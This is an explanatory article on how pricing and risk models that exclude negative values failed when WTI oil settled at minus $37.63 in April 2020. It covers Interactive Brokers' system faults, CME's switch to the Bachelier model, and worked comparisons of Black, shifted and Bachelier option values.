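# Models that leave out a possible outcome, and how they fail when regimes change

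## What it means for a model to leave out a possible outcome

On 20 April 2020 the benchmark contract for US crude oil settled at minus $37.63 a barrel. Many computer systems that brokers, traders and banks used could not represent a price below zero.

According to *Trading in NYMEX WTI Crude Oil Futures Contract* (2020), a staff report from the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the contract had never before traded below zero in the 37 years since the exchange listed it. But a negative price is logically possible. It means the seller pays the buyer to take the goods away, which can make sense when the goods are hard to store. Natural gas in West Texas had traded below zero in March 2019, and electricity in one European market did the same that May.

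Every model leaves something out, because whoever builds it has to decide which quantities to track and which values each can take. Those decisions limit what the model can express before any data arrive. "Model" here includes the formula a bank uses to price an option, the neural network that forecasts next week's oil price, and a rule in a price feed that discards numbers outside a set range. When a value occurs that the model cannot represent, the system often keeps running and produces a wrong number.

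### Futures, settlement, margin and options

A futures contract binds two sides to trade something on a later date at a price they fix now. The West Texas Intermediate (WTI) contract traded in April 2020 covered 1,000 barrels of oil for delivery at Cushing, Oklahoma. Anyone who still holds such a contract at expiry must deliver the oil or take it (US Energy Information Administration, *Low liquidity and limited available storage pushed WTI crude oil futures prices*, 2020). Traders who want no oil get out beforehand by making the opposite trade. A trader who has bought is "long" and gains when the price rises, while one who has sold is "short" and gains when it falls.

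The settlement price is the official price at which the exchange values a contract each day or at expiry. The clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers, uses it to calculate what each account has gained or lost since the day before. If a trader buys one 1,000-barrel WTI contract at $20 a barrel and the next settlement price is $18, the trader loses $2,000 that day. If the settlement price is instead minus $37.63, the loss is $57,630. A trader who assumed that prices could not fall below zero would have calculated a maximum loss of $20,000.

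Margin is the deposit that a trader leaves with the broker as security against such losses. The CFTC's *Futures Glossary* states that it is not part-payment for the goods. The trader puts up initial margin when opening the position. If losses push the account down to a lower threshold, the maintenance margin, the broker demands more money (a margin call) and may close the position if the trader does not pay. This arrangement depends on valuing the account correctly as prices change.

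An option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell at a price set in the contract, called the strike price. A put option is the right to sell, and a call option is the right to buy. The holder pays the seller of the option a fee, called the premium. If oil cannot fall below zero, a put with a strike price of $10 a barrel can never pay more than $10 a barrel. But if oil falls to minus $37.63, the seller of that put owes the holder $47.63 a barrel.

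### Hypothesis space, support and misspecification

A small forecaster illustrates the main terms. It takes the logarithm of each past oil price, predicts the next logarithm, and exponentiates the prediction to get a price in dollars. Analysts like logarithms because they turn equal percentage changes into equal steps, so a fall from $40 to $20 counts the same as a fall from $20 to $10. But the exponential of any number is positive. If the predicted logarithm is minus 10, the predicted price is about $0.000045, and at minus 100 it is far smaller but still above zero. The forecaster therefore cannot output a negative price, whatever its parameters or the price history.

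A model's hypothesis space is the set of all descriptions of the world that it can express or learn. For this forecaster, each description is a probability distribution over tomorrow's price, and all of them assign probability only to prices above zero. Tom Mitchell's textbook chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* explains that when designers choose how to represent hypotheses, they implicitly fix which hypotheses the program can represent, and therefore which it can learn.

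Mitchell's own example is a program that learns on which days a friend enjoys a water sport. Six attributes, such as sky and wind, give 96 kinds of day, and so 2<sup>96</sup> (about 8 × 10<sup>28</sup>) possible sets of enjoyable days. For each attribute, a hypothesis can require one particular value, allow any value or allow none. The program can therefore represent only 973 of these sets, which do not include "sunny or cloudy, but not rainy".

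The support of a probability distribution is the set of outcomes to which it gives more than zero probability or, for a continuous quantity such as a price, more than zero density. An excluded outcome is one that a model cannot represent, or to which it gives probability zero whatever the data. The support of the logarithmic forecaster is the positive numbers, so zero and minus $37.63 are both excluded outcomes.

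Misspecification is a broader idea than leaving out an outcome. A model is misspecified when the true process lies outside its hypothesis space, which can happen even if the model excludes no outcome. *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (Kato, Tax and Loog, 2022) describes an analyst who assumes that errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, when the true errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors occur much more often than the bell curve allows. The bell curve gives some density to every number, but its shape is wrong, and even infinite data would not correct it. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2026) separates out this part of a model's error, the gap between the truth and the best member of the hypothesis space, and notes that the training data do not affect it.

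A model that excludes something that can happen is always misspecified, but many misspecified models exclude nothing. Kato and colleagues hold that every model is misspecified, and if that is right, the label alone gives a risk manager little to act on. Exclusion is easier to establish, because a question such as whether a system can take in, store and output the number minus 1 has a yes-or-no answer.

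A regime change is a lasting or sudden change in the process that generates the data. In January 2015, for example, the Swiss National Bank stopped enforcing its ceiling on the value of the franc against the euro, and a different process then set the exchange rate. A regime change does not have to produce an outcome that the model excludes. The model may allow the new values even though they never appeared in the data used to fit it.

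### Zero, negligible and ignored

When people say after a shock that the model missed it, they can mean different things. The model may have given the outcome a probability of exactly zero, as the logarithmic forecaster does with negative prices. It may have given the outcome a positive probability that was too small to matter. Or it may have given a sensible probability, such as one in fifty, and the people who read the figure did nothing about it. That last case is a management failure, which changing the model would not fix.

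Giving an outcome a negligible probability is little different in practice from giving it zero. Suppose a second forecaster assumes that daily price changes in dollars follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (roughly, a typical size) of $2. Its support includes negative prices. But the May contract had closed at $18.27 on the previous trading day, so the settlement on 20 April was a one-day fall of $55.90, or 28 standard deviations. The bell curve gives a fall of that size or more a probability of about 10<sup>-172</sup>, so anyone who relied on this forecaster was no better prepared than someone who relied on the logarithmic one.

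The two forecasters differ when the analyst refits them the next day. Suppose each uses the last 100 daily changes, and the other 99 were of the usual size. The enormous fall raises the second forecaster's standard deviation from $2 to about $5.90, and multiplies the probability it gives to another such fall by about 10^150. That probability is still extremely small, and the bell curve is still a poor choice, but more days like that one would raise the estimate further. The logarithmic forecaster cannot use the observation, because minus $37.63 has no real logarithm. The analyst has to drop the day or alter the number, and either way the refitted model still produces only positive prices.

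The same difference between a very low probability and zero holds for models that revise their probabilities by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by how much better it predicted the evidence than the alternatives did. A one-in-a-million hypothesis reaches about even odds after six independent observations that each favour it ten to one. Basieva, Pothos and colleagues (2017) state in *Quantum probability updating from zero prior (by-passing Cromwell's rule)* that a very low starting probability needs a tremendous amount of evidence to become a high one, and that a starting probability of zero stays at zero. More data fed through the same model will not correct a zero, so somebody has to change the model.

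A model can still reasonably exclude some outcomes. A rainfall model, for example, loses nothing by leaving out negative rainfall. Kato and colleagues also point out that a larger hypothesis space is more likely to contain the truth but makes the best hypothesis in it harder to find. A limit is dangerous when it holds only under certain circumstances. The price of oil had stayed above zero for decades while there was nearly always somewhere to store it.

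Software can exclude an outcome even when the people who run it know the outcome is possible. *In the Matter of Interactive Brokers LLC* (2021), a settled CFTC enforcement order against a large online broker, found that the firm had notice before 20 April that oil prices could go negative but had not finished changing its systems to handle negative prices.

### Where exclusion enters

Exclusion gets into a system in four places:

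- Rules on accepted values: a programmer writes a check that prices must be positive, and the software discards or blocks everything else.
- The transformation or probability family: an analyst takes logarithms, or picks a distribution that exists only for positive numbers, and negative values drop out of the mathematics.
- The numeric range of a learned model's encoding: a network represents values with a fixed set of codes or a bounded output, and nothing in that set corresponds to a value beyond its ends.
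- Training data from one regime: developers fit the model to a period in which the outcome never occurred, so the fitting process gives them a model with little or no weight on it.

A simple rule about which values a system accepts can hide the evidence that a model is wrong. *Hypothesis space*, an encyclopedia entry by Blockeel, distinguishes the language in which a learning system records observations from the language in which it states hypotheses. Designers usually make the observation language wide enough for every possible observation, but often accept a narrower one for hypotheses. The model can then be wrong, but the evidence against it is still recorded where someone can see it. A price feed that discards negative prices narrows the observation language too, so that evidence is lost.

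An outcome missing from the training data is not always excluded in the strict sense. A model trained only on positive prices may still give negative ones a negligible but nonzero probability, in which case retraining on new data can help. Negative prices become truly excluded if the developers also use the training period to set hard limits, for example by taking the lowest price on record as the bottom of the scale. Even without hard limits, little theory applies. Tang and colleagues prove a bound on the error of a misspecified learner, but they assume throughout that every input has some chance of appearing in training.

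### Silent failure

A failure is silent when the system returns a plausible result instead of an error. Mitchell's water-sport program can fail this way with only three examples. Suppose three days differ only in the sky, and the friend enjoys the sunny and cloudy days but not the rainy one. FIND-S, the simplest algorithm in the chapter, starts from the sunny day and widens its hypothesis only as far as each new enjoyable day requires. After the cloudy day it has to accept any sky, because it cannot represent "sunny or cloudy". It then ignores the rainy day because it ignores all negative examples, which is safe only if the hypothesis space contains the right answer and the data contain no errors. It therefore returns a well-formed rule that wrongly predicts the friend will enjoy the rainy day.

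Some exclusions can cause visible errors. A computer asked for the logarithm of minus 37.63 will normally return an error or a "not a number" marker, which somebody may notice. But an earlier step may have clipped the negative number before it reached the logarithm. Clipping replaces any value beyond a set limit with the limit itself. If that limit is one cent, the formula receives a valid price and returns a valid-looking answer.

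If the trader who bought one contract at $20 has $25,000 in the account, a system that clips prices at zero reports a loss of $20,000 and a remaining balance of $5,000. If the margin requirement is below $5,000, no margin call goes out. The true loss is $57,630, and the trader owes the broker $32,630.

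## How trading systems handled the negative oil price of April 2020

Hundreds of Interactive Brokers customers had bought oil futures before the price fell below zero on the afternoon of 20 April 2020. The broker's software could neither show them the negative price nor use it to value their accounts. CME Group, which owns the New York Mercantile Exchange (NYMEX), where the main contract trades, had told firms 17 days earlier that it was preparing for negative prices. Interactive Brokers was already testing changes to its own system.

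### Why the price went below zero

The pandemic cut demand for oil faster than producers cut supply. In early March, OPEC and ten allied countries failed to agree on lower output. They agreed to a record cut in April, but it was not due to start until 1 May. Meanwhile the surplus went into tanks. According to the CFTC staff report on the episode, storage at Cushing was about 50% full in mid-March and 76% full on 17 April. The report also cites press accounts that companies had already reserved most or all of the empty space.

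The May contract's last day of trading was 21 April, so holders without storage at Cushing had to sell by then. Most had done so by 20 April, but 108,593 contracts were still open when that day's session began, about 69% more than the average at the same stage over the previous 12 months. Those contracts covered 108.6 million barrels, while Cushing's tanks hold 75.8 million. Few of those barrels would have been delivered, because traders normally close nearly all positions before expiry, but holders without storage had two days to find buyers for their contracts.

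The mix of holders was also unusual. On 20 April, producers and merchants, the firms most likely to have somewhere to store oil, held 14.7% of large traders' long positions, compared with 52.5% at the same stage over the previous year.

Many sellers used an order type called "trade at settlement", in which the two sides agree to trade at that day's settlement price, plus or minus at most 10 cents a barrel, before that price is known. Traders exchanged 164 contracts at the edge of that band in all of 2019, and 11,568 on 20 April 2020 alone. Sellers who urgently wanted to get out could not offer a bigger discount because the order type did not allow one. *Negative Oil & Nickel Squeeze* (Zimbidis and Sircar, 2026), relying on earlier work by Bouchouev, traces an important part of this selling to Bank of China, which had sold its retail customers an oil-linked product and bought futures to cover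 itself. When buyers ran out even at the maximum discount, the bank's remaining orders went into the ordinary market late in the session.

The session had opened on Sunday evening at $17.73. The fall sped up around noon on Monday, and the price dropped below zero at 2:08 p.m. New York time. Twenty minutes later it was minus $39.55, and at 2:29 it reached its low of minus $40.32. The exchange's automatic two-minute halts triggered more than 30 times in the May contract without stopping the fall.

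NYMEX calculated May's settlement price from June's because June had become the most active month. It subtracted the price gap between the two months, taken from trades between 2:28 and 2:30 that swapped one for the other. June settled at $20.43 and the gap was $58.06, so May settled at minus $37.63, which was $55.90 below Friday's settlement. All other months settled above zero, and the May contract expired the next day at $10.01.

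Accounts of the cause differ in how much weight they give to financial traders. CFTC staff describe the surplus, the storage shortage and the thin trading as factors that coincided, and say they do not identify a root cause. *When Benchmarks Fail* (Gilje, Ready and colleagues, 2026) uses new evidence and a simple theoretical model to identify a key catalyst, the unusually large long positions held by uninformed financial traders who could not take delivery. The paper argues that these positions also distorted the market's signal about demand and so put more pressure on storage, which would make the storage shortage partly a result of the trading.

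Zimbidis and Sircar go further in separating the price from the oil. They ask whether forced selling alone could push a quoted price below zero while the oil kept a positive value. In their model the quoted May price *P* is

*P* = *F* − *ε* × *R*

where *F* is the price the contract would have if every holder could take delivery. *ε* is the excess of long over short positions among traders who cannot take delivery, as a share of all open contracts. *R* is the amount by which traders expect May to end up below June, which is what it costs a trader to leave the May contract and buy June instead. A fall in *P* makes *R* larger, which lowers *P* again.

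Close to expiry, and ignoring interest, *R* is simply the June price *J* minus *P*. Putting that into the equation and solving for *P* gives

*P* = (*F* − *εJ*) / (1 − *ε*)

The quoted price is therefore negative whenever *ε* times the June price exceeds *F*. Zimbidis and Sircar assume that *F* was $13.14, which keeps the ratio of May to June the same as at midnight before the collapse. With June at $20.43, an *ε* of 0.5 gives a quoted May price of $5.85. The price falls below zero when *ε* passes 0.64 and reaches minus $37.63 when *ε* is about 0.87.

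That figure follows from the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured it. If *F* had been $5, the same arithmetic would give 0.73. The position counts in the CFTC staff report allow a rough check. At the start of the session, financial traders and those too small to report held 59,163 long contracts and 40,111 short ones. The difference is about 18% of the open contracts, and an *ε* of 0.18 would have left the price near $11.60. The CFTC's categories do not match the model's, however. The CFTC counts swap dealers as commercial traders, though they often hold futures to cover financial products, and Zimbidis and Sircar warn that commercial traders cannot always take delivery. The true imbalance was therefore probably larger than 18%, but the public figures do not show that it reached 87%. The model shows that forced selling could produce a negative price for oil that still had value. It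 does not establish whether a barrel at Cushing had any value that afternoon, and the paper also works out a version in which *F* can fall below zero.

A broker's software had to settle accounts at the quoted price, whatever had caused it. Oil companies whose sales contracts used the WTI price were also bound by it. Gilje and colleagues find that even producers far from Cushing, with no storage problem of their own, cut output sharply.

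### Seventeen days of notice

CME Group's first public notice, *Changes to Price and Strike Price Eligibility Flags for Certain Energy Products* (2020), was dated 3 April. In it, the exchange told customers that from 5 April its data feed would mark crude oil futures as eligible to trade at negative prices. But the exchange did not yet support such trading and would reject any negative order with the message "Price must be greater than zero", so the label on the contract temporarily contradicted the rule in the live market.

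On 8 April CME Clearing, the group's clearing house, published a plan for changing the model it used to value oil options. On 15 April, in *Testing Opportunities in CME's "New Release" Environment for Negative Prices and Strikes* (2020), it told firms that oil futures might trade or settle below zero, and that firms could immediately test their software in a copy of CME's systems. CME expected its own systems to work normally, because it had long listed products with negative prices. One was a futures contract on the price of WTI minus that of Brent, the North Sea benchmark. That difference is negative whenever WTI is cheaper.

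CME Group's *CME Globex Notices* (2020) again offered testing in an item dated 16 April, and promised that a later notice would announce any change to the live market. According to CFTC staff, the exchange told its members on 20 April, before the price fell below zero, that WTI and certain other energy contracts had no lower limit and could trade at negative prices.

Firms that acted on the first notice had 17 days to prepare before prices went negative, while those that waited for the test environment had five, including a weekend. Confirmation that the live market would accept negative prices came on the same day that prices fell below zero.

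### What failed at Interactive Brokers

Interactive Brokers' customers did not hold the main NYMEX contract. Like many brokers, the firm does not let customers keep it close to expiry, because it ends in physical delivery. The customers held two contracts that settle in cash, with no delivery of oil: a NYMEX contract called the E-mini and a WTI contract on another exchange, ICE Futures Europe. Both took their settlement price from the main contract, so these customers still settled at minus $37.63.

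The trouble started in the price feed, a system named in the CFTC order as "Ticker Farm". It supplied live prices to customers' screens and to the firm's internal systems, and it rejected negative prices in the two oil contracts as errors. Such filters are common and usually useful, because an unexpected minus sign is far more often caused by a corrupted message than by a real trade.

Once the price fell below zero, customers did not see it properly and could not enter orders to sell their long positions. They also could not enter negative limit orders. A limit order is an instruction to trade at a stated price or better, so a customer willing to pay $5 a barrel to get rid of the contract would have needed a limit of minus $5. Market orders, which accept whatever price is available, did not reliably help. If a customer placed one while the price was above zero and the price fell below zero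 before the system passed the order on, the system could report that it had not sent the order. Yet some customers' buy orders did go through at negative prices.

The third fault was in the credit system, which checks whether each account has enough money behind its positions. When an account falls short of its margin requirement, Interactive Brokers normally sells the positions automatically and immediately. On 20 April the credit system never received the negative prices, so it overstated the value of accounts with long positions and did not trigger the liquidation of accounts that were short of margin at the correct prices. Its output showed no obvious error because each account still had a plausible balance.

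Automatic sales would have reduced these losses only if buyers were available. Prices first turned negative only 22 minutes before the settlement period ended. The best offer to buy the main contract that day was for an average of four contracts, half as many as a week earlier.

The screens, the order system and the credit system all failed because the firm's settings for crude oil contracts treated any price below zero as a mistake and rejected it.

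### A margin rule that was correct above zero

The fourth fault was in a different part of the software, a system called "Credit Manager", which checked that a customer had enough spare money for the initial margin before it accepted an order. On 20 April, the firm's margin requirement was $8,462.50 for each long WTI contract. But for long positions, the system required only the lower of that amount and the contract's notional value, which is the price multiplied by the number of barrels.

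The rule's cap on the deposit follows from the assumption that prices cannot go below zero. Under that assumption, someone who buys 1,000 barrels at $2.50 can lose at most $2,500, and a deposit of $8,462.50 would be more than three times the worst possible loss. If the price can go negative, the buyer can lose more than $2,500, and the cap is no longer justified.

As long as oil was above about $8.46 a barrel, the notional value was more than $8,462.50 and the cap had no effect. Below that, the deposit fell with the oil price. The table shows how many contracts a customer with $84,625 available could open at different prices, and how much they would lose at settlement.

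| Price at purchase | Margin asked per contract | Contracts that $84,625 could open | Loss per contract at minus $37.63 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | $8,462.50 | 10 | $47,630 | $476,300 |
| $5.00 | $5,000 | 16 | $42,630 | $682,080 |
| $2.50 | $2,500 | 33 | $40,130 | $1,324,290 |
| $1.00 | $1,000 | 84 | $38,630 | $3,244,920 |

At a price of $2.50, the cap allows about 3.4 times as many contracts as the normal requirement, which is close to the CFTC's finding that customers could open more than three times as many as they should have. The loss on each contract barely depends on the purchase price, because most of the loss comes from the price falling below zero. The required deposit, however, shrinks towards zero as the price falls. A customer who thought that oil at $1 had little further to fall could therefore take on a very large position with a small deposit just before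 the worst losses.

Removing the cap would have limited how many contracts each customer could hold, and so how much each could owe. The deposits would still have been too small, because a loss of $40,130 is almost five times the full margin of $8,462.50.

### What the firm knew

The price feed and the margin cap relied on the same assumption. The firm already knew about the problem with the feed and was working on it, but it discovered the flaw in the margin cap only afterwards, while reviewing the day's trades. The CFTC order calls this flaw latent.

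Asking whether the system could accept a price of minus $1 would have exposed the first problem but not the second. At a price of $2.50, every number in the margin rule is positive, the format is correct and the calculation runs. Finding the fault requires asking why the rule has a cap and whether a buyer can lose more than the purchase price.

The firm corrected the margin calculation on 21 April, for trading on the 22nd. By 22 April it had also fixed enough of the other problems for customers to see negative prices and enter orders at them. The speed of these repairs suggests that the programming was not the main obstacle, although a firm in a crisis will also put more people on a job and accept less testing.

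In September 2021, the CFTC found that Interactive Brokers had failed to supervise its systems diligently, because staff knew negative prices were possible and did not manage the risk. The firm settled without admitting or denying the findings. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Dawn D. Stump Regarding Settlement with Interactive Brokers*, Stump (2021) agreed that the firm had broken the rule but objected to part of how the agency treated it. Firms can earn a lower penalty by promptly reporting their own misconduct, but Stump did not accept that Interactive Brokers should have had to report before 20 April that its software could not handle a price that had never occurred, that might not occur, and that the firm was already preparing for.

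That is a reasonable point about reporting, but the firm still should have protected customers while the work was unfinished. A broker that knows its system cannot represent a price can stop accepting positions exposed to that price, which is easier than writing new software. The firm already kept customers out of the deliverable contract near expiry, and it could have done the same for the cash-settled ones. It did so after the event, when it stopped customers from opening positions in the last five trading days.

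Interactive Brokers compensated 272 customers by cancelling what they owed and crediting the money they had lost. To qualify, a customer had to have held a long position through settlement and been logged in at some point between 2:08 and 2:30 p.m. The CFTC set restitution at $82.57 million, an average of about $304,000 per customer, and credited the company's payments in full toward that amount. It also imposed a civil penalty of $1.75 million.

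The firm offered each of them the difference between a settlement price of zero and the actual one, or $37,630 on a 1,000-barrel contract. This covered only the losses from the price falling below zero, the range that the software had rejected, so someone who bought at $2.50 a barrel still lost $2,500 per contract.

### The clearing house's plan

CME had foreseen that its option models might fail. They use the logarithm of the futures price, so they cannot produce a value when that price is negative. CME Clearing (2020) published its plan on 8 April to assure firms that it had a tested way to keep markets working. If WTI futures for any month settled between $8 and $11 a barrel, it might switch its oil options to the Bachelier model, which allows negative prices and which it already used for options on price differences. If any month settled below $8, it would switch from the next trading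 day. Gasoline and heating oil had similar triggers, at 20 to 30 cents a gallon and below 20 cents.

The plan identified the right problem and the right substitute, but its trigger was weak. It could give advance warning only if the price settled between zero and $11 on at least one day before turning negative. On Friday 17 April the May contract settled at $18.27, well above the range in which CME might act. At the next settlement it was at minus $37.63, far below the level at which CME had to act, so the price was already negative when it first met the trigger.

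A one-day fall of $18.27 would have looked extremely unlikely to anyone judging by ordinary days. The plan allowed for oil prices below zero, which the option formula ruled out, but its timetable still depended on the price getting there in fairly small steps. A trigger based on live prices would have left at most hours to respond, since the session opened at $17.73 on Sunday evening and the price was at zero by 2:08 p.m. on Monday. A trigger based on something other than price, such as full tanks at Cushing in the week before expiry, would not have depended on how the price fell.

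The plan also had two requirements that were hard to meet together, that the switch take effect on the trading day after the trigger and that firms get one day's notice. After Monday's settlement, CME announced the change on Tuesday in CME Clearing's *Switch to Bachelier Options Pricing Model* (2020) and applied it from the margin calculation at the end of trading on Wednesday 22 April. The main May contract had expired on Tuesday, and no other month of that contract had settled below zero on Monday, so the switch now served to prepare for a negative settlement in a later month.

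CME then listed options with negative strike prices on 22 April and, from 26 April, allowed negative prices and strikes for 14 more energy products, according to the 23 April issue of CME Group's *CME Globex Notices* (2020).

The switch to the Bachelier model lasted a little over four months. From 31 August, CME returned every product it had switched to the model it had used before, either Whaley or Black 76 (CME Clearing, *Transition Back to Whaley and Black 76 Options Pricing Methodology*, 2020). These products included options on Dutch and British natural gas, which had not been part of the April switch.

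CME still switches between measuring price changes in dollars and measuring them as a percentage of the price. In May 2026 it announced a change to the volatility floor in its margin model for crude oil (CME Clearing, 2026). The floor is the smallest price swing the model will assume, and it keeps deposits from shrinking too far in quiet periods. CME decided to replace a normal floor, which is set in dollars, with a lognormal one, which is set as a percentage of the price, so that deposits would cover a steadier share of a contract's value. The new floor does not prevent the model from considering negative prices, but it gives less protection in dollars as oil gets cheaper. A 2% floor is $1.20 a barrel when oil costs $60, and 20 cents when it costs $10.

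## Price models that rule out negative values, and what replaced them

In April 2020 CME replaced a model of percentage changes in price with an older model of dollar changes, which the French mathematician Louis Bachelier proposed in his doctoral thesis in 1900. Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published the percentage model in 1973, and Black adapted it to futures in 1976. Alòs, Nualart and Pravosud write in *On the implied volatility of European and Asian call options* (2025) that Bachelier's model never became popular because it allows negative prices.

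### Two ways for a price to move

Today's futures price is *F*<sub>0</sub>, and the price at the option's expiry, *T* years from now, is *F<sub>T</sub>*. Both models use Brownian motion, *W*, as their source of randomness. It is a running total of very small independent random steps, and its value after *T* years, *W<sub>T</sub>*, follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of √*T*.

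In the Black model, each small change in price, d*F*, is a random percentage of the current price:

d*F* / *F* = *σ*<sub>B</sub> d*W*

Here d*W* is the random step, and *σ*<sub>B</sub> is the volatility, the typical size of a year's moves as a fraction of the price. A contract at $20 therefore moves by twice as many dollars as one at $10. In the Bachelier model, the price level makes no difference:

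d*F* = *σ*<sub>N</sub> d*W*

The volatility *σ*<sub>N</sub> is now in dollars. Adding up all the small changes gives the price at expiry:

*F<sub>T</sub>* = *F*<sub>0</sub> exp(*σ*<sub>B</sub>*W<sub>T</sub>* − *σ*<sub>B</sub><sup>2</sup>*T*/2) in the Black model

*F<sub>T</sub>* = *F*<sub>0</sub> + *σ*<sub>N</sub>*W<sub>T</sub>* in the Bachelier model

The first line multiplies a positive starting price by an exponential, so, like the logarithmic forecaster, it gives negative prices a probability of exactly zero. As the price falls, its dollar moves shrink in proportion, so it can approach zero but never reach it. Higher volatility does not change this. At 1,000% a year, half of all paths that start at $18.27 are below 28 cents after a month, but none is below zero. Swishchuk, Roldan-Contreras and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Option Valuations of Futures Contracts with Negative Underlying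 Prices*, note that many commodity trading and risk systems have this model hard-wired.

An option's value is its average payoff under the model. With strike price *K*, and ignoring interest, the Black formulas are:

Call = *F*<sub>0</sub> *N*(*d*<sub>1</sub>) − *K* *N*(*d*<sub>2</sub>)

Put = *K* *N*(−*d*<sub>2</sub>) − *F*<sub>0</sub> *N*(−*d*<sub>1</sub>)

where *d*<sub>1</sub> = ln(*F*<sub>0</sub>/*K*) / (*σ*<sub>B</sub>√*T*) + *σ*<sub>B</sub>√*T*/2, and *d*<sub>2</sub> = *d*<sub>1</sub> − *σ*<sub>B</sub>√*T*.

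The Bachelier formulas are:

Call = (*F*<sub>0</sub> − *K*) *N*(*d*) + *σ*<sub>N</sub>√*T* *n*(*d*)

Put = (*K* − *F*<sub>0</sub>) *N*(−*d*) + *σ*<sub>N</sub>√*T* *n*(*d*)

where *d* = (*F*<sub>0</sub> − *K*) / (*σ*<sub>N</sub>√*T*).

*N*(*x*) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below *x*, and *n*(*x*) is the height of the curve at *x*. The chance that the price finishes below the strike is *N*(−*d*<sub>2</sub>) in the Black model and *N*(−*d*) in the Bachelier model. These pricing probabilities include the market's reward for bearing risk, so they may not match anyone's forecast.

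The Bachelier formulas use the difference between *F*<sub>0</sub> and *K* instead of the logarithm of their ratio, so they still work when the current price is negative.

Comparing the two models fairly requires matching their volatilities. *A Black–Scholes user's guide to the Bachelier model* (Choi, Kwak and colleagues, 2021) sets *σ*<sub>N</sub> = *σ*<sub>B</sub> × *F*<sub>0</sub>, which makes the models behave alike over short periods. An option struck at the current price is then worth about 0.4 × *σ*<sub>N</sub>√*T* in either model, a formula many traders use for quick estimates.

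### A put struck at zero

Suppose the futures price is $18.27, the settlement before the collapse, annual volatility is 200%, and the option has one month to run. The matched Bachelier volatility is 2 × $18.27 = $36.54 a year, or $10.55 over the month.

For a put struck at $18.27, the Black value is $4.15 a barrel and the Bachelier value is $4.21. Someone who compared the models only on options struck near the current price would have little reason to prefer either. For a put struck at $5, the Black value is 2 cents and the Bachelier value is 52 cents.

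A put struck at zero pays only if the price goes negative, so its Black value is exactly nothing. In the Bachelier formula *d* is 18.27/10.55, or 1.73, which gives a 4.2% chance of a price below zero. The put's value is then

−18.27 × 0.0416 + 10.55 × 0.0890 ≈ $0.18 a barrel

or about $180 for a contract of 1,000 barrels. A trader who relied on the Black model would gladly sell this put for a dollar. If the contract then settled at minus $37.63, the trader would owe $37,630.

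The Bachelier model handles the zero-strike put sensibly, but it has the same weakness as the bell-curve forecaster with a standard deviation of $2. Its standard deviation over one trading day (1/252 of a year) is $2.30, so the fall on 20 April was about 24 standard deviations, with a probability of about 10<sup>-130</sup>. Even after a month, the chance of a price of minus $37.63 or less is about one in 17 million. Annual volatility would have to be roughly 1,600% to make the one-day fall a three-standard-deviation event.

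Allowing negative prices in a model therefore does not correct the probabilities it gives to extreme outcomes. A firm that used the Bachelier model to decide how much money to hold against a bad day's losses would still have held far too little.

### Returns across zero

Many risk calculations use returns, or daily price changes, instead of prices, and a negative price disrupts these too. The log return is the logarithm of the ratio of today's price to yesterday's. When the price fell from $18.27 to minus $37.63, that ratio was −2.06, which has no real logarithm. The next day's ratio, from minus $37.63 to $10.01, was also negative. One negative settlement price therefore removes the two largest moves from the series of returns.

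Percentage changes can still be calculated when prices are negative, but they no longer mean what users expect. The price fell by 306% on 20 April. The next day it rose by $47.64, but the usual formula gives a change of minus 127% because it divides the gain by a negative starting price. The log return is defined again when both prices are negative, but it has the wrong sign. If a price goes from minus $10 to minus $20, the log return is +0.69, although anyone who held the contract lost $10 a barrel. The calculation produces no error message because the ratio of the two prices is 2, which has a valid logarithm.

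The same problem affects risk systems that build scenarios for tomorrow by applying past percentage changes to today's price. If every past price was positive, no past fall exceeded 100%, so no scenario goes below zero. Once the price is negative, applying a 10% fall raises it, for example from minus $37.63 to minus $33.87.

Measuring price changes in dollars avoids these problems. The changes for the two days are −$55.90 and +$47.64, which can simply be added. But a $2 move matters much more when oil costs $10 than when it costs $100, so dollar changes from years of expensive oil may be a poor guide to years of cheap oil.

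### Interest rates below zero

Bond traders had met the problem years earlier. Large depositors will accept a slightly negative interest rate because storing a lot of cash requires vaults, guards and insurance, and it is hard to pay a foreign supplier in banknotes. Economists had long treated zero as the floor because banknotes pay zero interest, and anyone facing a negative rate could withdraw cash and keep it. Denmark's central bank took a policy rate below zero in 2012, the European Central Bank followed in 2014, and by early 2015 the Swiss rate was minus 0.75%. UK regulators later had to ask banks whether their systems could handle negative rates.

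The floor under interest rates, like the one under oil prices, depended on cheap storage, but the cost of storing money also limits how far below zero rates can go.

Banks had often used the Black formula for options on interest rates, with a forward interest rate in place of the futures price. Because the formula measures volatility relative to the level of the rate, the volatility it required rose sharply as rates approached zero. Suppose a rate typically moves by half a percentage point a year. The matching Black volatility is 10% when the rate is 5%, 100% when it is 0.5%, and 1,000% when it is 0.05%, although the rate still moves by the same amount. At zero or below, no Black volatility exists. The formula also gives a value of zero to a floor struck at zero, an option that pays out when the rate is negative, so a bank that relied on it would have charged nothing for this protection.

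The log-normal assumption fitted interest rates badly even before they turned negative. According to Choi and colleagues, the evidence that rates move in proportion to their level is weak, and fixed-income desks widely used the Bachelier model even before the 2008 crisis, quoting and managing swaptions (options on interest rate swaps) by Bachelier volatility. The MOVE index, a gauge of expected swings in US Treasury bonds, also uses Bachelier volatilities. Many bond traders therefore had a working alternative when rates fell below zero. They also had more warning than oil traders, because rates took years to fall that far.

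### Moving the floor

Trading desks that wanted to keep the Black formula could add a constant to the rate before taking logarithms. With a constant of three percentage points, a rate of minus 0.5% becomes 2.5%, which has a logarithm. This is the shifted, or displaced, log-normal model. The user replaces *F*<sub>0</sub> and *K* in the Black formula with *F*<sub>0</sub> + *s* and *K* + *s*, where *s* is the constant, and adjusts the volatility. The model allows every value above −*s* and gives everything at or below −*s* a probability of zero.

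The table applies a $30 shift to the oil example. All three models have the same dollar volatility at the starting price.

| | Black | Shifted by $30 | Bachelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices the model allows | Above $0 | Above −$30 | Any |
| Put struck at $18.27 | $4.15 | $4.20 | $4.21 |
| Put struck at $5 | $0.02 | $0.28 | $0.52 |
| Put struck at $0 | Nothing | $0.04 | $0.18 |
| Chance of a price below zero in a month | Zero | 1.9% | 4.2% |
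| Chance of −$37.63 or lower in a month | Zero | Zero | 1 in 17 million |

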